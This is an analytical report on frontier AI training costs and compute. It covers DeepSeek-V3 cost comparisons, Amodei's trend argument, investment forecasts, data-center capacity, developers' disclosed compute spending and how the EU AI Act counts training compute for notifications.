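How much DeepSeek appeared to have saved depended mostly on which figure its cost was compared with. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* traced the popular comparisons to two remarks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and Amodei had said that current models cost $100 million and that some in training cost "more like $1 billion". Neither explained which costs he was including. Altman's figure could cover the final training run alone, since 30,000 GPUs at $3 an hour for 50 days would cost $108 million, or it could also include experiments and failed runs.

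DeepSeek's figure is 18 times smaller than $100 million and 180 times smaller than $1 billion. It is only five times smaller than $30 million, a training cost that would fit Amodei's later remark that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's".

Llama 3.1 405B is a fairer comparison, because Meta also published the chip-hours used to train it. At $2 per chip-hour, the training cost comes to $62 million, 11 times DeepSeek's total, and *How DeepSeek Did It* reports that DeepSeek-V3 performed better. But Meta had released its model only five months earlier. Extrapolating from these two models would imply that costs fall by a factor of more than 300 a year, which is implausible. Much of the cost difference came from Meta's decision to build a dense model.

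Closed developers may also have already been using similar methods. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* judged that three to five other laboratories had implemented many of DeepSeek's engineering techniques well. If so, those laboratories could have cut their costs by less than the comparison with Llama suggested.

### What forecasters expected

The forecasts came within days of the sell-off in Nvidia's shares. According to Mudgill (2025) in *DeepSeek*, the investment bank Jefferies wrote that a rethink of how much computing power AI needs "could cause 2026 AI capex to fall (or not grow)". Capex, or capital expenditure, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. In another note, Jefferies called DeepSeek "evolution, not revolution" and the market's reaction largely overdone, according to Fortune.

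Louis-Vincent Gave, of the research firm Gavekal, was more definite. In *Another Sputnik Moment* (Gave 2025), published on January 27, he wrote that the AI bubble would now start to deflate. He thought the hundreds of billions that American technology companies had spent looked like it would never earn a return, and that DeepSeek seemed to be taking the industry back to being "open-source and capital-light".

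Arvind Krishna (2025), the chief executive of IBM, forecast costs rather than investment. In a Fortune commentary on February 4, he wrote that training and running AI models would become cheap, just as storage and processing had after being very expensive in the early days of computing. A week later he told Bloomberg that "usage will explode as costs come down" (*IBM CEO says DeepSeek moment will help fuel AI adoption*, The Edge Malaysia, 2025). Krishna had a commercial interest in this view because IBM promotes smaller, open models.

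His two predictions show why cheaper AI doesn't necessarily reduce demand for chips. If the cost of a task falls to a quarter and people run ten times as many tasks, they need two and a half times as much computing.

Some analysts doubted from the start that spending would fall. Colello (2025) kept Morningstar's valuation of Nvidia unchanged on January 28 because he did not expect the leading cloud companies to pause their plans. The brokerage Bernstein said DeepSeek had not built "OpenAI for $5 million".

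### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered the forecasts in the January 2025 essay where he disclosed the rough cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He argued that the cost of a given level of performance had been falling for years, and that companies had responded by training better models instead of spending less.

Amodei illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose a $1 million model can solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If better methods make training four times as efficient, a company can reach 60% for $25 million, or keep spending $100 million and reach about 72% on the same curve. Amodei expected companies to keep spending as much or more, because a more capable model is worth so much. The cost of training a frontier model would then not fall, even though the cost of reaching a given level of performance did.

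To estimate how fast costs were falling, he started with research his team published in 2020, which put algorithmic progress at about 1.68x a year. He thought progress had sped up since then, and noted that the 2020 figure excluded gains from hardware and from using it more efficiently. He guessed that the rate in early 2025 was about 4x a year.

#### Was DeepSeek on the trend?

Amodei described DeepSeek-V3 as close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the older model and cost $30 million, the trend alone predicts

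$30 million ÷ 4^(7/12) ≈ $13.4 million

$30 million ÷ 4^(10/12) ≈ $9.4 million

DeepSeek's $5.6 million is lower than this by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. That factor is proportional to the $30 million figure, which is only an assumption.

| Assumed cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trend cost 7 to 10 months later | How far DeepSeek was below the trend |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $6.3–8.9 million | 1.1x–1.6x |
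| $30 million | $9.4–13.4 million | 1.7x–2.4x |
| $40 million | $12.6–17.8 million | 2.3x–3.2x |
| $50 million | $15.7–22.3 million | 2.8x–4.0x |

The last row matches Epoch AI's estimate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute, which would cost about $50 million at $2 per chip-hour. The trend would fully explain DeepSeek's cost only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost $12 million to $18 million, which is hard to describe as "a few $10M's".

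Amodei explained the remaining gap with a second adjustment. He judged that DeepSeek-V3 was worse than the leading American models by about 2x on the scaling curve, so it should have cost half as much to train. With a $30 million starting cost, that lowers the prediction to between $4.7 million and $6.7 million, and DeepSeek's figure falls in the middle of that range. Amodei's own calculation combined a threefold to fourfold fall in cost with the factor of two. By that calculation, a model eight times cheaper would still be normal, and he concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

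That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Amodei gave no measurement for the factor of two, though he said Claude remained notably ahead in many tests and much better at real-world coding. The rate of 4x a year was also a guess. At 3x a year, DeepSeek's cost would be 2.2x to 2.8x below the trend from a $30 million start, before any adjustment for quality. At 10x a year, Epoch AI's later best guess for all training, it would be between 1.4x below the trend and slightly above it. Amodei also didn't say whether Anthropic's cost was based on rental prices, as DeepSeek's was. DeepSeek may have been on trend or up to a few times more efficient, but not 18 or 180 times.

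Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. Anthropic competes with it and depends on investors willing to pay for large amounts of computing. He also wrote the essay to defend American controls on chip exports to China, which would matter much less if a few thousand chips were enough to build a leading model. He was open about that purpose, and his arithmetic doesn't depend on his policy views, but he supplied all of its least certain inputs.

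### Did a given level of performance become cheaper?

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4 covers a longer period and doesn't use Amodei's numbers. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 6.4 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Its cloud cost was perhaps $80 million, 14 times as much. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so the compute needed to train a model of GPT-4's quality fell by 2.9x a year and the cost by 4.6x. If the GPT-4 estimates are right, these are minimum rates, because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model. They make Amodei's 4x look reasonable, though the GPT-4 figures are secondhand.

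Later open models give more direct evidence, because their developers published chip-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collected several of these figures. The table below prices each chip-hour at $2.

| Model | Released | Disclosed chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | What the hours cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2.79 million (H800) | $5.6 million | Final training run |
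| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 0.26 million (H800) | $0.5 million | Reinforcement learning only |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 2.1 million (H100) | $4.2 million | Training run |
| Apertus-70B | September 2025 | About 6 million (H200) | $12 million | Training run |

The most informative of these is gpt-oss-120b, because it is an open model from OpenAI, a mostly closed developer. OpenAI trained it with a quarter fewer chip-hours than DeepSeek-V3 and presented it as nearly equal on core reasoning tests to o4-mini, a small reasoning model it had released that April. Performance at that level is well beyond DeepSeek-V3 in mathematics and programming. If the chip-hours needed to match a given model fell by a factor of four each year, matching DeepSeek-V3 in August 2025 would have taken about 1.2 million. OpenAI used 2.1 million for a better model, which is consistent with that trend but not enough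 to estimate its rate. OpenAI also drew on techniques from its larger internal models, and the 2.1 million chip-hours exclude the computing used to develop them.

MiniMax-M1 shows how easily a figure like DeepSeek's can mislead. Its developer, the Chinese company MiniMax, put the cost of reinforcement learning at $0.53 million, for three weeks on 512 chips. That figure excludes an earlier step, in which MiniMax trained an existing base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. The model has 46 billion active parameters, so that step took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost roughly $3.4 million at DeepSeek's speed and price. That is about six times the cost of the reinforcement learning, not counting the original base model.

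Not every new model benefits from the trend, because a developer gets the savings only by adopting the more efficient methods. Apertus, from Switzerland, is a dense model with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as Llama 3 70B about a year and a half earlier. Its developers had other priorities, including broad language coverage and respect for data owners' rights.

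The developers' own figures, which did not exist when Amodei and Krishna made their forecasts, are fairly strong evidence that a fixed level of performance became cheaper to reach. How quickly the cost fell is less certain, because the models have different strengths and some learned from the outputs of more expensive ones. Learning from a stronger model makes it cheaper to catch up with the frontier, but a developer trying to advance the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

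### Did the next closed flagship become cheaper?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after the sell-off, is the clearest example of the behavior Amodei described. It cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, like its predecessor, and Anthropic used the efficiency gains to make a better model. However, it came too soon to be a response to DeepSeek, and the cost figures for both models come from Anthropic.

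xAI went further in July 2025. Grok 4 cost about $490 million, more than the roughly $390 million that OpenAI had spent on GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimates. If xAI benefited from DeepSeek's published methods, it did not use them to reduce the bill.

GPT-5 is the best evidence that DeepSeek's low training cost did foretell cheaper closed models, since its final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. But the savings came mainly from reinforcement learning, and Amodei's essay had already noted that companies were working to raise their spending on that stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. By September 2026 OpenAI had probably returned to larger runs with GPT-6. A January 2025 prediction that OpenAI's next flagship would be cheaper to train than GPT-4.5 would have held for about a year.

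The forecasts about investment fared worse. The Star (2025) reported that, within two weeks of the sell-off, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had announced or reaffirmed very large spending plans for 2025. A year later, the big American cloud companies planned to spend more than $600 billion in 2026, up 36%, according to *Did everyone forget about DeepSeek?* (2026). Krishna himself warned in December 2025 that companies such as Google and Amazon could not make a profit at the rate they were spending on data centers, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune.

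| Forecast | Cost at fixed performance | Frontier cost or investment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferies, January 2025: AI capex could fall or stop growing in 2026 | No forecast | Wrong | Strong, from company plans |
| Gave, January 2025: technology becomes "capital-light" again | Right that it was falling | Wrong so far; returns on the investment still unknown | Strong for spending |
| Krishna, February 2025: training and running costs fall | Right | No sign of a lasting fall | Moderate |
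| Amodei, January 2025: about 4x a year, with savings reinvested | Right; rate plausible | Right about reinvestment, too high on the size of runs | Moderate |

Amodei's forecast did best, but he expected American companies to use DeepSeek's innovations "soon" to train multi-billion-dollar models, and by December 2026 no publicly known final training run had cost even $1 billion. The forecast looks better if he was counting all the R&D compute behind a model, but then his figure isn't comparable to DeepSeek's $5.6 million, which covers one run.

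## What do data centers and company accounts show?

AI companies' computing power and spending have grown at least as fast as forecasters expected. Since 2025, they have also grown much faster than the largest known training runs. But data centers and company accounts can only set upper limits on what a particular model cost, and most published estimates fall well below those limits.

The number of chips in a data center limits how many operations a training run there can perform in a given time. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. But OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, and Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centers, so a company's total chip count gives a safer limit.

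A training run can't cost more than the company spent on all its computing while the run lasted, so a compute bill sets a similar upper limit in dollars. But the bill also covers experiments and abandoned models, and usually the computing used to serve customers.

### The largest data centers

In December 2025 the largest AI data center was Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. It could perform 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Lee calculated this from Epoch AI's estimates of GPT-4's compute and training time and of the site's computing power in 16-bit arithmetic.

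At 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, 23 GPT-4 training runs come to 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is almost as much as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025. Fairwater Atlanta could have supplied the training compute for Grok 4 in about a month and for GPT-4.5 in a little over two weeks.

The table compares this with other large sites. Most sizes are in H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The last column assumes 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, except for the two Fairwater sites, where it uses Lee's counts.

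| Site | Date | Capacity | Largest 90-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | December 2025 | 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Project Rainier, Indiana (Amazon) | End of 2025 | 470,000 H100-equivalents | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 1 and 2, Tennessee (xAI) | End of 2025 | 550,000 H100-equivalents | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 2 alone | Target for 2026 | 1.4 million H100-equivalents | 4.3 × 10²⁷ |
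| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Projected for the end of 2027 | Over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |

The Rainier figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the Colossus figures from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* page described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center, as Lee had expected.

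The owner of a site isn't always the company that trains models there. Amazon built Rainier for Anthropic, and in 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. An estimate of Grok's training compute that assumed xAI could still use all of Colossus would count too many chips.

### How much computing does each developer have?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last column below gives the largest training run each could have completed in 90 days if it had used all of that computing power for the run.

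| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Largest 90-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 4.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 3.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |
| SpaceXAI (xAI, now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |

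Even the smallest of the five had enough chips for almost four runs the size of Grok 4 in three months.

The figure for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company has disclosed that its computing used 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. An H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A newer GB200 draws about 2.09 kilowatts and does the work of 2.5 H100s. At these rates, 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.3 million H100s. The estimate of 1.74 million H100 equivalents reflects a mix of the two, with some older chips.

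Epoch AI checked its power-based estimate against OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing that spending by plausible rental prices gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, within 6% of the power-based estimate. The gap is wider for the end of 2024, with estimates of about 385,000 based on power and about 506,000 based on spending.

Anthropic's total is less certain. It relies on an investor memo in which OpenAI, a direct competitor, estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of what OpenAI had. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. The Rainier campus supports a high total, since it alone had 470,000 H100-equivalents and Anthropic also rented chips elsewhere.

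Deciding which chips to count is difficult for Google and Meta because both companies own far more than their AI laboratories use, and neither publishes how it divides them between those laboratories and other work, such as ad recommendations.

#### The buildout in 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the previous year's amount. Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, and expected their computing power to grow about fourfold. That would give OpenAI around 7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic almost 5 million.

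Loan agreements show some of Anthropic's expansion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced about $15 billion of debt for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. That is as much capacity as OpenAI thought Anthropic had in total at the end of 2025. Investors also committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which an equipment company leases to Anthropic. The company will draw the money in stages as the chips arrive, so capacity can become usable a year or more after a deal is signed.

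### What share goes to final training runs?

Outsiders can use a company's total compute spending to estimate training costs only if they know how much of it goes to final training runs. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 are estimated to have accounted for about 10% of its $5 billion in R&D compute spending.

Epoch AI based its $5 billion estimate for R&D compute on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for serving customers. OpenAI had spread the cost of its research compute over "multiple years" in these accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research in 2024. If the cost was spread over three years, R&D compute would be $6 billion and final runs would make up 8% of it. If the cost was not spread at all, the figures would be $4 billion and 12%. The documents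 date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs itself, for models that OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to the end of March 2025. GPT-4.5, at about $390 million, makes up roughly four-fifths of the total, so the 10% share depends mainly on the estimate for that one model. If GPT-4.5 had cost $95 million, as the lower estimate from its benchmark scores implies, the share would be under 4%. OpenAI's accounts are compatible with either figure.

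#### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They publish most of their models, which makes the final training runs easier to estimate. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the cost of the models it released about one quarter later, to allow for the delay between training and release.

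| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Basis of the R&D figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% | Press reports of investor documents |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Listing documents |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Listing documents |

The totals for the Chinese companies are more reliable than OpenAI's, but the shares are still estimates. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations, varying utilization, chip prices and, where a company had not disclosed enough, the number of operations. They assumed much lower utilization for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

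MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is probably too low, because the R&D total still includes the experiments for those models. Z.ai's share could be too high, because its disclosed spending covers computing from outside suppliers but not its own hardware.

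These figures are also shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run, with more failed jobs and idle time, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations than of the cost.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs, because they can copy methods others have already tested. MiniMax fits that pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to establish what determines the share.

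### What Anthropic has disclosed

The best data on a closed developer's total spending come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its planned stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported that compute and infrastructure expense almost quadrupled, from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* extended the series back to 2023 and forward to the third quarter of 2026.

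| Period | Anthropic's compute spending | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | Epoch AI (You) |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | Press reports |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | Press reports |
| January to June 2026 | $8.9 billion | Company filing |
| July to September 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Epoch AI (You) |

Anthropic now spends more on compute in a quarter than it did in all of 2025. Its third-quarter spending is equivalent to almost $40 billion a year, about 90 times its 2023 total.

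The filing can also be used to check the earlier press reports. If Anthropic spent $6.8 billion in 2025, including $2.3 billion in the first half, it spent about $4.5 billion in the second. Spending would then have roughly doubled every half-year, which is believable.

Anthropic's losses are a poor guide to its compute costs. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter and attributed it largely to computing. But revenue that quarter was $17 billion, well above the compute bill, so compute alone cannot explain the loss. In the first half of the year, $72.4 billion of the company's $80.7 billion loss was an accounting charge, mostly for changes in the value of notes and other financing.

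#### Training or serving?

According to Epoch AI, The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which Epoch AI takes to mean all R&D compute. The same report gave a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies that serving customers cost $2.7 billion. These two costs add up to the reported total of $6.8 billion, but this is weak confirmation because all the figures came from the same outlet.

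The expense in the filing appears to include both. If it covered only training, a 2025 total of $4.1 billion would mean that spending fell from $2.3 billion in the first half to $1.8 billion in the second, even though the company was expanding quickly.

The 2025 split can't be applied to 2026. Serving customers cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025. Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 was about $33 billion, so at the old rate serving alone would have cost about $20 billion, more than the company's entire compute bill of just under $19 billion. Anthropic must have cut its serving costs relative to revenue, raised its effective prices, or both. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, noted a similar change in the company's own measure of efficiency, revenue divided by compute costs, which rose from 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second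 quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's split also shifted, with R&D falling from almost three-quarters of its compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. A forecaster who treats all of a company's compute growth as growth in training will therefore overestimate the size of its training runs.

Anthropic has published some details of how it divides its R&D compute. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how they allocate computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives two of Anthropic's figures for one week in July, when 6% of R&D compute went to safety work and about 12% to research that AI systems carried out themselves. Neither figure shows the share used for a final training run, and a single week could miss such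 a run.

### What SpaceX has disclosed

SpaceX acquired xAI before filing its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in May. Huxiu's *SpaceX公布招股书，目标估值高达2万亿美元* (2026) reported that SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $818 million, an operating loss of $2.469 billion and capital spending of $7.723 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Adding the revenue to the loss gives operating costs of about $3.3 billion for the quarter. That is almost seven times Epoch AI's $490 million estimate for Grok 4, but it covers the whole AI business in a quarter well after Grok 4 was trained. The $7.7 billion is even less useful for estimating the cost of a model, because it buys equipment that SpaceX will use for years and partly rent to others. Anthropic alone agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029.

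The business totals therefore can't test the estimate for Grok 4. The data centers show only that a run of that size was feasible. At their end-of-2025 size, the Colossus sites could have supplied Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours in 19 days.

### Estimating final runs from an R&D budget

The shares for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai suggest a simple way to estimate what a closed developer spends on final runs. Anthropic's $4.1 billion of R&D compute in 2025 gives

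$4.1 billion × 10% = $410 million

$4.1 billion × 23% ≈ $940 million

This range covers all the final training runs behind about a year of releases, so a single model would have cost less. Training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 would together cost about $330 million, based on Epoch AI's compute figures and assuming 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. That is 8% of the R&D budget, which leaves room for the models that Anthropic released later in the year.

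The fit is only weak evidence that the individual figures are right. Opus 4 accounts for about $210 million of the $330 million. If its true compute was 2.5 times Epoch AI's estimate, the three models would have cost about $650 million, which is still within the range.

The table repeats the calculation for other budgets. For OpenAI in 2025, it uses half of the reported $16.3 billion. For Anthropic in 2026, it uses two possible R&D shares because the actual share is unknown.

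| Company and period | R&D compute | Final runs at 10% | Final runs at 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026, if R&D took 30% | $5.7 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026, if R&D took 60% | $11.4 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.6 billion |

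There are good reasons not to rely on these ranges. The low of 10% comes from a year in which OpenAI trained an unusually large model, and the share could be much lower in a year without one. GPT-5, for example, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's R&D budget grew by more than half. The high of 23% comes from a company that spent a small fraction of what OpenAI did and may have saved on experiments by copying others.

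The balance between experiments and final runs may also have changed since 2024. Companies now use AI agents for research, which adds to R&D compute outside the final run and so lowers the final run's share. Reinforcement learning raises that share by making the final run more expensive. Without a recent figure from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 10–23% is a rough guide to what was affordable, and a developer's share could easily fall outside that range.

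### Which forecasts fit the figures?

*Compute Forecast*, the supplement to AI 2027, has done well so far. It projected that the leading AI company's compute would grow 40-fold between the end of 2024 and December 2027, or 3.4x a year. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5x in 2025. The evidence for that figure is fairly strong because it comes from OpenAI's own power figures, which OpenAI published after the forecast. Reaching the 2027 target would take about 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. Twelve gigawatts would power about 11 million H100-equivalents at the average efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 chips, so OpenAI would need chips about 40% more efficient on average to reach the target. That is plausible, given how much the GB200 improved on the H100.

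Growth at that rate may become harder to sustain. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that they had 15 to 20% of operating capacity at the end of 2025, so they could keep doing this for a few years.

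The investors who expected DeepSeek's cheap model to reduce demand for computing were wrong about both developers' spending and cloud companies' investment. OpenAI's compute bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. Its leaked audited accounts for 2025 support a figure of about that size. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, the accounts show total costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest computing supplier.

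Company totals can also rule out one estimate of a single model. The LifeArchitect.ai figure for GPT-4.5 implies 2.8 billion H100-hours. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 during 2024. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, the whole fleet running nonstop that year would have supplied only about 1.9 billion hours. This test is stronger than one based on the Arizona cluster because it doesn't depend on where OpenAI trained the model.

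The other disputed estimates all fit within the limits. Anthropic had about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, enough for a run of 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Training Claude Opus 4 would have taken about a quarter of that capacity by Epoch AI's estimate. Training Claude Mythos would have taken 14 to 36% of the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025, based on guesses of 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Google DeepMind's chip total for the end of 2025 doesn't set a useful limit for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because Google released that model in February 2025.

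The totals are more useful for explaining why the largest runs fell behind their trend. The chip shortage that held OpenAI back in early 2025 eased within a year. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken 84% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2024 but only 19% at the end of 2025. OpenAI therefore had enough computing power to train the 10²⁷ FLOP model that AI 2027 predicted for late 2025, though no such run is known. AI 2027's next step was a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, which would have required almost twice OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 to finish in 90 days. Fairwater Wisconsin could complete one in just over two months if Microsoft builds it as projected.

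OpenAI seems to have used a shrinking share of its computing power for its largest training runs. GPT-4.5's cluster was about a third of the company's likely fleet in mid-2024. The 100,000 or so Grace Blackwell chips behind GPT-6 are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and a smaller share when it released the model. Training cost fell even further as a share of compute spending. GPT-4.5 took almost 6% of OpenAI's 2024 compute bill, while a 90-day run for GPT-6 would take less than 2% of the $50 billion planned for 2026. Projecting the cost of a flagship model from the company's total spending would have given a figure more than three times too high.

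This also makes it hard to score forecasts when the forecaster did not specify what spending to count. Amodei's January 2025 forecast of millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, for example, could refer to a company's total spending or to a single training run. If he meant the total, he was right about the scale of investment, since OpenAI and Anthropic are now spending tens of billions a year. No known training run has come close to his forecast, although developers' budgets are now large enough for one that costs a billion dollars.

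## What have regulatory compute notifications confirmed?

Regulatory notifications have confirmed almost nothing that outsiders can check. Developers must tell the European Commission how much compute they used to train their largest models, which is the number forecasters try to estimate, but the Commission keeps the information confidential. American rules set thresholds ten times higher, which would better test the disputed estimates, but they don't require developers to publish a compute figure either. Forecasts of how many models would cross these thresholds look too high so far.

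### The duty to notify the Commission

Under the EU's AI Act, the most advanced general-purpose models count as posing "systemic risk", and their developers must assess and reduce that risk. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is included unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will.

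Notification can happen before training starts. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers reserve compute well in advance, so they should estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep tracking the total, because later training of the same model adds to it.

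Each notification should give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explain how the developer estimated it. Developers may use any method they believe to be accurate within 30%. If OpenAI reported 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5, a 30% margin would put the true value between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10²⁶. Outside estimates are much less precise. Benchmark imputation was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, even for open models.

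The Commission may not have that figure yet. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. Those include GPT-4.5, the Claude models up to Opus 4, and Gemini 2.0 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-5 a few days after the cutoff, but it might also qualify for the 2027 deadline, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one pre-training run as the same model. If OpenAI built GPT-5 on GPT-4o, as outsiders generally guess, it could argue that the model had been on the market since 2024.

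### How the Commission counts compute

The Commission's total covers more than the final training run. It includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that the developer keeps private. It leaves out exploratory research, failed experiments, safety testing and the training of any larger model the developer distills from.

Synthetic data can add a lot to the total. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so producing each token the developer keeps takes about 20, and training on it takes another six. If the generating model is the same size as the one being trained, the two steps together take about 26 operations per parameter, more than four times the six for training alone.

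Under the rule, if a larger OpenAI model generated some of GPT-5's training data, the compute used to generate that data would count toward GPT-5's training compute, but the compute used to train the larger model would not. Epoch AI had left this question open.

Developers can calculate a model's total training compute from their hardware use or from the model's size and training data, as outsiders do, but with the actual figures. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its number format, so 8-bit operations count in full.

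### What has become public

The duty to notify has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, notes that the penalties chapter took effect in 2025 without fines for developers of general-purpose models. During that year the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, received information from developers and discussed compliance with them.

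Since enforcement began on August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, require safety measures and withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give developers a stronger reason to report accurately, but they do not make the reports public.

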